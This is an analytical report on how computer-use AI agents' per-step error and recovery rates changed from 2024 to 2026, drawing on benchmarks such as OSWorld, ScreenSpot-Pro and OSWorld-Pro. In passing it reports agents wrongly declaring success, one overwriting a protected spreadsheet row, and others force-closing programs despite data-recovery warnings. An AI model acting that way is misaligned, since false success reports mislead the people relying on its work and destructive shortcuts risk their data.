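Of the 300 tasks, 53 are classed as involving several applications, probably including these 12 workflows. Shen and colleagues describe such tasks as harder than single-application ones, but divide their main results by platform. In the failures they examined, agents often did something that looked right but left a calendar event or follow-up message missing or inconsistent. Agents also lost track of their work within one application. In a travel-booking program, one agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

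## Whether newer models make fewer errors per step

The best computer-use agents of late 2026 click far more accurately than those of 2024. It is less clear how far their overall error rate per step has fallen, because nobody appears to have used the same method to count every error in runs from several model generations. The available tests each count something slightly different.

### Misplaced clicks in 2024

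Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The model often wrote a correct, detailed plan and then sent the click to the wrong coordinates. After one miss, the agent tended to click again and miss again, or to open a pop-up or an unrelated program and then couldn't get back.

These runs were limited to 15 steps. If 75% of them contained at least one misclick, and misclicks were spread at random, at least 9% of steps were misclicks (1 − 0.25^(1/15)). The true rate in failed runs was probably higher, because misclicks came in clusters.

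METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* cites the same figure but attributes 75% of the failures to misclicks. METR suggests this as one possible reason why 50% horizons for computer use in March 2025 were about 50 times shorter than in other domains. However, Xie and colleagues reported only that those runs contained misclicks, and a run with a misclick can fail for another reason.

Their other results suggest that misclicks alone caused far fewer than 75% of the failures. GPT-4V completed 5.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also had the accessibility tree, which lists each element's position. If misclicks had been the only obstacle in three quarters of the failed runs, and the list had prevented them, success would have risen to about 76%. The list can't prevent every misclick, but GPT-4V clearly had other problems too. Asked to reduce an image's brightness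 in GIMP, for example, the agent couldn't identify the right menu and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. METR also doubted that clicking was the whole explanation, because horizons were similarly short on WebArena, a benchmark where agents can read the page's structure as text.

### Finding small targets

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests the ability to locate things on a screen separately from planning and software knowledge. It contains 1,581 high-resolution screenshots, mostly of professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, each with an instruction that refers to one element. The model succeeds if the point it chooses falls inside that element. The targets fill 0.07% of the screenshot on average, which on a 1920 × 1080 screen would be a square with sides of about 38 pixels.

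| Reported | Model | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with a search method | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | 52.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% |

Li and colleagues and *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) report the 2025 results, and OpenAI reports the 2026 results, all measured without tools. The share of targets that the best model missed fell from 81% to 7% in under two years. Part of this gain probably comes from model size, since OS-Atlas-7B and GUI-Spotlight are small specialised models and the 2026 models are large general ones.

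Scores also depend on whether a model can zoom in. In the search method, GPT-4o predicts where on the screen the target might be, and OS-Atlas-7B then processes an enlarged image of that area. This more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score without further training. A similar tool may explain why LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* lists the older GPT-5.2 at 86.3%, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's result without tools.

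Most targets in ordinary work are larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, so these figures don't measure error rates there. If GPT-6 Astra missed 7% of its clicks, it would miss about two in a 30-click task. In ordinary work, an agent also sees a new screenshot after a miss and can try again, which ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't allow.

### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) reported how agents perform on complete tasks that require precise clicking and typing. The 52 tasks involve editing files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents see only screenshots and cannot access the files directly. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

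GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. In 2024, no model that Xie and colleagues tested completed more than 7% of OSWorld's office tasks from screenshots alone. The two tests use different programs and scoring, so the difference overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount, but most of the difference must reflect real improvement.

On these tasks, five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They may still have misclicked. The checks cover only the saved files, so agents lost no points for misclicks they corrected before saving.

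Most of the remaining losses come from misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points to reading errors. The share is large for the leading models, but they lost very few points overall. All of Opus 5.5's lost points, and more than 80% of Terra's, came from two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Terra 99.6%.

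For Terra and three weaker models, between 29% and 54% of losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. The simple model of a run treats errors as independent, so a second attempt would often avoid them. Misreading the same value every time is more like being unable to do the task, so better reading may show up as newly solvable tasks rather than as a lower error rate.

Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same tasks with code tools and no browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, so working through the screen still lowers their accuracy slightly. This result is for fairly short tasks, most of which allow 120 turns.

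### Steps that make progress

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows which kinds of action go wrong in longer runs. The benchmark divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and most subgoals depend on earlier ones. One task, preparing a quarterly business review, has 13 subgoals, which include creating a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, adding a chart, and putting that chart on a slide.

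An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the whole run, including screenshots. It labels each step with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A task counts as complete when the agent has completed every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible.

The judge is much better at recognising a completed subgoal than at recognising progress. It matched the human verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It scored 74.7 on judging whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1 for a human reviewer. The completion rates in the table are therefore more reliable than the shares of steps that made progress.

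| Model | Tasks completed | All steps | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 80.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 89.6% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 53 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 49.7% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 201 |
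| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.7% | 32.3% | 29.6% | 11.3% | 41.4% | 127 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next (125B) | 55.1% | 73.4% | 72.4% | 53.9% | 76.6% | 75 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 63.1% | 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 49 |

The four middle columns give the share of steps that advanced a feasible subgoal. The remaining steps include redundant checks as well as errors. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

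Opus 4.8 clicked more accurately than Opus 4.7 but completed hardly any more tasks. The share of clicks that made no progress fell from 13.7% to 7.5%, and the share of drags and moves that made no progress fell from 59% to 26%. The completion rate rose by one point, well within the noise of a single run, while steps per task fell by a third. Opus 4.7 had probably been correcting or working around most of its misplaced clicks already, so more accurate clicking mainly saved time.

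Alibaba's Qwen models improved much more on both measures. From Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.8, at almost the same size, the share of clicks that made progress rose from 30% to 72%, and the task completion rate rose from 17% to 55%. This is the clearest sign in these results that fewer errors per step can accompany a large gain in completed tasks. Other abilities may have improved at the same time, so it doesn't prove that better clicking caused the gain.

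However, a model can make progress on most of its steps and still fail to complete the task. Qwen 3.8 27B made progress on 80.0% of its steps, almost the same share as Opus 4.7, but completed less than half as many tasks. It also took only half as many steps, so it may often have stopped before the work was finished, which need not lower its share of productive steps.

Misclicks also remain common in some 2026 models. Wang and colleagues describe MiniMax M3 missing the button to close a window, an error they rarely saw from Claude or GPT-5.6 models. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld, so a fairly high score on short tasks doesn't guarantee accurate clicking.

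### The error rate implied by short-task scores

OSWorld scores alone give a rough per-step error rate, e, if we assume that every run takes 30 steps (the approximate average given by *OSWorld 2.0*), every task is solvable, and the agent never repairs an error. The success rate is then (1 − e)^30. GPT-4's 12.24% in 2024 implies an error on 6.8% of steps. The 86.0% that Yutori lists for Claude Fable 5 implies an error on 0.5% of steps, about one thirteenth of GPT-4's rate.

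This calculation combines every cause of failure into one number, so the result summarizes the scores and is not a measured error rate. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps, no repairs, every task solvable | 6.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4 takes 15 steps, its actual limit | 13.1% | 0.50% |
| Agents repair half of their errors | 13.5% | 1.0% |
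| Faulty tasks cap scores at 90% | 6.4% | 0.15% |
| GPT-4 can do only 20% of tasks at all | 1.6% | 0.50% |

The implied improvement ranges from about threefold to more than fortyfold. The last two rows matter most. Many of Fable 5's remaining failures may be due to the faulty tasks that Epoch AI found rather than to model errors. If GPT-4 lacked the skills for most tasks, much of the apparent fall in later models' error rates came from tasks becoming solvable.

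The implied error rate per step also depends on the benchmark. Opus 5's official OSWorld score of 83.4% implies a rate of 0.6%. On OSWorld-Pro, it completed 75.7% of tasks in an average of 76 steps, which implies 0.37%. MiniMax M3 failed 71% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, but its implied rate is only 0.6% because the calculation counts every wasted step as a step without a lasting error.

Lasting errors are much rarer than wasted steps. On OSWorld-Pro, 13.5% of Opus 5's steps made no progress. If each of those steps had made the task fail, Opus 5 would have completed almost no 76-step tasks. Most of the wasted steps were therefore harmless, or Opus 5 made up for them later.

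### Errors that remain on longer tasks

The behaviour labels from *OSWorld 2.0* show how often agents had trouble with the screen on tasks that mostly take a person more than an hour. The screen-problem label covers misreading the screen and clicking in the wrong place. It excludes isolated slips, so it marks trouble that mattered to the run. Each run can have several labels.

| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
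|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen problem | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Drift from the plan or instructions | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Plausible result, but details wrong or missing | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Substantial work through the visible interface | 26.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.5 had the fewest screen problems largely because it relied on code instead of the screen. It worked through the visible interface in only 29 of its 108 runs, compared with 87 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had screen problems in 22 runs and Opus 4.7 in 50, so GPT-5.5 had more relative to how often it used the interface. This comparison is rough because a run can have a screen problem without much interface work.

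Wrong or missing details were far more common than screen problems and were often unrelated to clicking. In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a workbook while new messages keep changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed an approval.

Clicking and typing errors that spoil a task have therefore become rare for the strongest models since 2024, at least in familiar office programs. These models still lose points on short tasks by misreading the screen. On long tasks, the models of early 2026 mostly failed because they overlooked a requirement or got a detail wrong. These errors may be no rarer per step than in 2024, when agents often failed before getting far enough to make them.

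## Whether newer models recover better from errors

Nobody appears to have measured how often successive generations of a computer-use model repair known errors. Several tests from 2026 measure recovery on the desktop, but their published results mostly compare models from different makers. Tests that compare success across task lengths mostly use text agents. Better recovery may explain part of the gains since 2024, but no published result shows that it does.

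### What a recovery test needs

To measure a recovery rate, a test has to start from a known error. Researchers can plant an error in a run that was going well, or label one that an agent made itself. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test for agents that call software tools, does both. It includes 14 kinds of planted error and separates recent errors from those that have spread over several rounds. An agent can often fix a recent error by redoing one action, but if later work depends on the error, the agent has to find and redo that work too.

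*SecondChance* (2026) points out that a fair comparison of how well two agents recover requires both to face the same error from the same state. Otherwise, a careful agent that makes only subtle errors could appear worse at recovery than a careless one that makes obvious errors. Testers also have to confirm that the error can be fixed. If an agent has permanently deleted the only copy of a file, its failure to restore the file doesn't measure its ability to recover.

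*SecondChance* also distinguishes between telling an agent that something went wrong, telling it where, and telling it how to fix the error. If an agent succeeds after being told only that something went wrong, it was able to fix the error but had failed to notice it.

A repair can also be incomplete and cause new errors. In one example from *Lost in Recovery* (2026), an agent is aligning text on several slides. After a repair, the alignment button is still highlighted, and the agent clicks it without first selecting the text. In another, an agent is changing a document's font. After a repair, it scrolls to look for Times New Roman as if the font menu were open again, but the menu is still closed. A test that counted an error as repaired once the agent went back would overestimate the recovery rate.

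### Recovery tests on the desktop

GUI-RobustEval, the benchmark in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), replays an agent's run up to an error the agent made, then has a model continue from that point. In one run, the task is to stop a website from opening when the browser starts. The agent changes the setting correctly but then moves on to unrelated settings. The model OpenCUA takes over and does the same, removing Bing from the list of search engines without recognizing that the task was already finished.

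OS-RecoveryEval, from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), is based on 619 runs with a labelled root-cause error, such as working on the wrong set of records or entering a wrong file path. An agent takes over one of these runs and tries to finish the task, either unaided or with one of two levels of hint. The table shows how many states each agent recovered from at the shallowest takeover depth. The last column is the unaided count divided by the count with the stronger hint.

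| Agent | No hint | Weaker hint | Stronger hint | Unaided, relative to stronger hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 63% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 11 | 14 | 18 | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 14 | 21 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 58% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| All six | 48 | 63 | 86 | 56% |

The first column can't be used to rank the agents by recovery rate, because each agent apparently resumes its own runs in this test, which the paper calls self-takeover, and so faces different errors. An agent that fails less often also has fewer chances to recover.

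The last column is more informative. It shows that at least 86 states were repairable, because an agent recovered from each of them with a hint. The agents recovered from 48 without help, so their combined recovery rate on repairable states was at most 56%. The hints did not operate the computer for them, so many of the other failures came from not noticing the error or not knowing what to do about it.

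Like other samples of failed runs, this one leaves out errors that agents fixed straight away, so it probably underestimates recovery in ordinary use. The test also doesn't measure progress over time, because the table doesn't include two generations of any model family. Running Claude Opus 4.5 through Opus 5 from the same set of states would show whether recovery has improved within that family.

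### Three generations of Claude on OSWorld-Pro

The closest available comparison between generations measures how long a model keeps trying. On OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues counted the steps each model spent on completed, failed, and impossible subgoals.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible subgoals completed | 91.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Steps per completed subgoal | 8.7 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
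| Steps per failed feasible subgoal | 18.9 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Steps per impossible subgoal | 32.2 | 12.1 | 9.5 |

The newer models give up much sooner, which is an improvement when a subgoal is impossible. When the subgoal is feasible, giving up sooner could mean that the model detects a dead end faster, or that it abandons a repair that would have worked. Opus 4.7 completed the largest share of feasible subgoals, although all three models finished about the same share of whole tasks.

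These results give no sign that better recovery drove the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The clear gain was that Opus 4.8 wasted about seven steps per task, down from 19. Both models completed about 77% of tasks. If every wasted step were an error that would spoil the task unless corrected, that completion rate would imply recovery rates of 98.6% for Opus 4.7 and 96.4% for Opus 4.8. These are not real recovery rates, because most wasted steps are harmless.

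### Repair on long tasks

Other labels from the run analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* describe what agents did after something went wrong. In the last row of the table, each run counts towards only one approach.

| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated recovery attempts without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
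| Searching and retrying was the dominant approach | 2.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 42.6% |

The first label covers retries, resets and redundant checks that give the agent too little new information to make progress. It marks unproductive behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often an agent successfully repaired an error. A run with several quick repairs and one long loop can still receive the label.

Stopping too early was about equally common in all four models. GPT-5.5 received this label in 90 runs, almost as many as the 94 tasks it failed. It had the fewest unproductive recovery attempts, but this may be partly because it stops readily, since an agent that never checks its work won't get stuck trying to fix it.

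Agents also noticed problems without acting on them. In the purchase-order task, where new messages keep changing the rules, agents often didn't fully correct an early decision in response to later evidence once that decision had become part of the plan. When Opus 4.7 rebuilt a machine part or edited a video, it spent a long time making repeated corrections and got parts of the structure right, but it never produced the exact result.

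Agents sometimes risked further damage when trying to get past an obstacle. When LibreOffice showed an unexpected prompt, one agent repeatedly force-closed the program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 force-closed applications in 11 runs and Opus 4.7 did so in 12.

### Why time spent on repair is not a recovery rate

In the same analysis, which divides each run into five-step windows, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's activity. For Opus 4.7, recovery made up under 2% and repair about 3%, which together come to about 16 steps in its average run of 318. A 16-step loop is easy to notice in a run but hardly affects the totals, so the low share is compatible with the high rates of unproductive recovery in the table.

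Yuan and colleagues see the low share as a weakness and expect large gains from more self-repair. They may be right, but the share alone doesn't support this, because time spent on repair depends on how many errors the agent makes, how many it tries to fix and how long each attempt takes. The next table shows four hypothetical agents on a 300-step task.

| Errors | Attempted repairs | Steps per attempt | Successful repairs | Time on repair | Recovery rate |
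|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6% | 90% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 100% |

The first three agents spend the same amount of time on repair, but their recovery rates range from zero to 90%. The fourth spends almost no time on repair and still repairs every error. A newer model could therefore spend less time on repair because it makes fewer errors, fixes them faster or overlooks more of them. In the real results, MiniMax M3 spent the most time on correction and completed the fewest tasks of the four models in the table.

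### Stronger and weaker text agents

Another approach is to see whether stronger models lose less success as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four length groups by estimated human time, with 33 tasks from each field in each group. The agents used text tools to read files, run commands and search the web. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, yielding 23,392 completed runs.

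The table shows success in the standard set-up. The odds factor is the odds of success on the shortest tasks divided by the odds on the longest.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 2 hours | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 3.9 |
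| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 9.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 6.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 3.8 |

The three leading models still complete about 80% of the longest tasks, only 11 to 14 percentage points less than in the shortest group. However, their odds of success fall by a factor of 3.2 to 3.9, close to the median of 4.0 for the other seven models. These factors are imprecise, especially for models that fail few short tasks, but they don't suggest that the odds fall less with length for stronger models. The results would look much the same if the curve of success against task length had shifted towards longer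 tasks, which either fewer errors or better recovery could cause.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to persist instead of recovering. They assume that an agent needs about twice as many steps for the second length group as for the first, and four times as many for the third. If errors were independent, a model's success rate on the second group would then be the square of its rate on the first, and its rate on the third would be the fourth power. Mistral Nemo would complete 28.6% of tasks in the second group by this calculation, but it completed 12.1%.

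Applying the same formula to all ten models gives a weaker result. Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B clearly fall short of the prediction in the second group. In the third, only Qwen3 30B does, and eight of the ten models do better than predicted. The leading three models do better than predicted in both groups. The faster decline is therefore mostly limited to a few weaker models and to the step from very short to medium tasks.

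Those drops may also occur because the models lack skills that most of the longer tasks require. Mistral Nemo's success falls sharply in the second group and then barely changes, which seems to fit that explanation better than accumulating errors. Success also depends on the type of work. Of the tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68.2% in web research but only 12.1% in software engineering.

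Khanal and colleagues also cite early failures as evidence of persistent errors. They report that long runs were more likely than short ones to end before the agent finished the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended this early rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But these failures could equally mean that longer tasks are harder from the start.

Their measure of "meltdown", an agent's collapse into incoherent behaviour, doesn't measure recovery either. It flags a run when the variety of tools in a five-call window rises above 1.711 bits of entropy. Three tools give at most 1.585 bits, so the window must include at least four. Listing a folder, reading a file, searching the web and writing a result would be enough. An agent that repeats one failing command scores close to zero, so it isn't flagged. This may be why DeepSeek V3, one of the best models,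 has the highest meltdown rate on the longest tasks, at 19%.

### Where success collapses on a controlled task

Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* varies the number of steps more precisely. It tests nine models, mostly from 2024, in 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task. In one of them, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to reveal the next. A longer chain requires more of the same work but no new skill. The table shows success for six of the models.

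| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

In both the Qwen and Llama pairs, the larger model stays reliable for longer, but its success rate then collapses too. On a logarithmic axis, this is closer to the same curve shifted toward longer tasks than to a flatter curve, though the percentages suggest only about 15 runs per cell. For some models, success also falls faster than a constant chance of failure per step would predict. Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success rate at eight steps would imply 76% at 16, but it reached only 13%.

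Something about long runs therefore made later steps more likely to fail. Part of the cause was that the agent sometimes produced output the test could not read as a valid action. This happened in 21% of runs across the study and became more common with length. A model that formats its actions more reliably would do better on this test even if it were no better at recovering from errors.

Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error, which typically came about a third of the way through a run. This is direct evidence of poor recovery, but the tasks make recovery hard. In one task, the agent makes a series of edits to a short piece of text, and a single wrong edit makes every later version wrong, even if the agent makes the remaining edits correctly. Some of the fall in accuracy within a run therefore comes from earlier, uncorrected errors rather than new ones. Recovery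 should be easier for computer-use agents because the screen often shows the result of a mistake.

### Guiding another person through a task

A more recent comparison, by a different group from the one behind OSWorld-Pro, includes several generations of models but tests a different kind of work. In *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), models guide a person, simulated by a second AI model, through household and workplace tasks. The guiding model sees what the simulated person sees and gives spoken instructions for them to carry out, such as how to clear up broken glass safely.

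Across eight models and 120 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58. They measured length as the number of actions in a reference solution, scaled separately within each of six kinds of task. The decline appeared in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and kind of task. They call the result provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some labels from saved runs. They report a single slope for all eight models, so the slope doesn't show whether success declines less for stronger models.

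Results by type of task give a rough substitute. On decision tasks, which often depend on judging a single scene, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 50% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 85%. On planning tasks, which require the model to keep track of progress and adjust, they succeeded on 20% and 25%. The newer model improved more on the tasks that need less sustained work, but these differences are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks of each type.

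The benchmark scores error detection separately. Opus 4.8 passed 36.4% of these checks and Opus 5 passed 54.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 46.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 51.1%. Few other results show whether successive models get better at noticing errors. But to recover, a model must also correct the error, and skill at spotting a problem in a kitchen may not carry over to spotting a wrong value in a spreadsheet.

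Being able to correct mistakes didn't make the tasks easier overall. In a static version of the benchmark, the models saw recorded images and answered one question, without being able to act or recover. Fable 5.1 gave an acceptable plan on 65% of the planning tasks in this version, but led the person to complete only 25% of them in the live version. The 40-point gap is approximate because the two versions are scored differently, but carrying out a plan seems to have introduced more errors than the model could repair.

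### When one error leads to another

Making errors may itself affect how well a model recovers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, so that only execution could go wrong. The models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were visible in the conversation. This effect was no weaker in larger models, but it was weaker in models that reasoned before answering.

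In the simple model, repairing half of all errors is as good as halving the error rate. But a repaired error can stay visible in the agent's history. If that makes later errors more likely, preventing an error would be more valuable than repairing it. The table shows what happens if the first repaired error doubles the agent's error rate for the rest of the run.

| Agent | 100 steps | 300 steps |
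|---|---|---|
| 0.6% errors, none repaired | 55% | 16% |
| 1.2% errors, half repaired, no after-effect | 55% | 16% |
| 1.2% errors, half repaired, error rate then doubles | 48% | 8% |

The lingering effect of earlier mistakes makes success fall faster with task length. If newer models reason more and are therefore less affected by their earlier mistakes, their success could fall more slowly with length even if they repair the same share of errors as before. Nobody appears to have tested this on computer-use agents.

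Deleting the agent's history as a remedy also removes information the agent needs. When Mittal shortened the history, the odds of success fell by half with each doubling of task length, rather than by about a third with the full history. In their second set-up, Khanal and colleagues let the agent save observations to a notepad that it saw at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, six of the ten models did worse with the notepad, and none did noticeably better.

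## Whether more tasks have become solvable, or failures have become rarer

A newer agent may also succeed more often because it can do tasks that its predecessor could not do at all. The best way to test this explanation is to run both agents repeatedly on the same tasks. A rough comparison of two OpenAI models on short computer-use tasks suggests that about two fifths of the gain came from new abilities and the rest from more consistent success on tasks the older model could already do. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for tasks of an hour or more.

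### Failures bunch together

Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on *OSWorld 2.0*, where tasks average 27 checks. If it had passed each check independently with that probability, it would have completed about one task in ten million (0.548^27), but it completed 20.6% of tasks. To complete that many with independent checks, it would have needed a 94% chance of passing each one.

Failures also cluster in the same runs. MiniMax M3 had a partial score of 22.3%. If it had passed or failed each check independently, about 0.1% of its runs would have scored zero, whereas 45% did. Both calculations are approximate because some checks count for more than others, but the unequal weighting cannot explain differences this large.

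Bunching alone doesn't show that the agent lacks an ability. An agent that opens the wrong file early may fail most of a task's checks, then do everything correctly on its next attempt. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish such bad luck from a task the agent would fail every time.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks illustrated. Failing a task every time suggests that the agent lacks an ability the task needs, or that the task is faulty. Succeeding only sometimes suggests that the agent has the ability but that something varies between runs, such as where it clicks or how it reads an unclear instruction.

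However, an agent may be able to solve a task that it has never solved before. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made a combined eight attempts at each of these 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The changes may have made those seven tasks solvable, but the original agent might also have solved them with more attempts, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

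The same caution applies to comparisons between model generations. A model that solves a task one time in ten would need 29 runs before its chance of failing them all dropped below 5%, and computer-use benchmarks rarely run a task more than five or ten times.

### Repeated runs on software tasks

The largest set of repeated runs comes from METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They calculated that if a model's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a person, its runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. The observed figure was 83%.

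Tasks of the same length therefore differ widely in how hard they are for a given model. Runs might also agree because those launched together share technical problems. Zhao found that runs from the same batch did not clearly agree more than runs from different batches, although the test could have missed a modest difference.

Some tasks are harder for every model, but part of the agreement is specific to one model and one task. Nguyen and Fithian added a separate term for this to their statistical model because a task's general difficulty and an AI model's general ability did not fully account for the results. *OSWorld 2.0* reports scores that may reflect similar differences in computer use. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that need visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), but a lower one on the six tasks where the agent has to ask the user something (43.1%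 against 52.0%).

In METR's data, tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so a model that gains the abilities needed for one part of this range will probably improve across all of it at once, rather than on the shortest tasks first. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is unknown whether computer-use tasks have a similar range.

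### Two generations on OSWorld

Success on short computer-use tasks has become much more consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran several models three times on each OSWorld task. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on each of their 50 representative tasks. It solved 42 tasks every time, two four times and six never, which gives it about an 86% chance of solving a randomly chosen task from the set three times in a row.

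| Model | Success in one run | Success in three runs out of three | The same, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (in the Agent S3 framework) | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.2% | 85.6% | 66% |

All four models succeed three times in a row more often than they would if every task were equally hard for them, so their failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Requiring three successes in a row lowers GPT-5's score by 12 points and GPT-6 Astra's by less than two.

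A longer test of GPT-5 helps separate its failures by cause. Over ten runs, GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) gives an average success rate of 62.6% over ten runs for the same model and framework. If that average applies here, the failures divide as follows.

| | GPT-5, ten runs | GPT-6 Astra, five runs |
|---|---|---|
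| Tasks solved every time | 36% | 84% |
| Tasks solved sometimes | 42% | 4% |
| Tasks never solved | 22% | 12% |
| Failed runs, as a share of all runs | 37% | 13% |
| – on tasks never solved | 22% | 12% |
| – on tasks solved sometimes | 15% | 1% |

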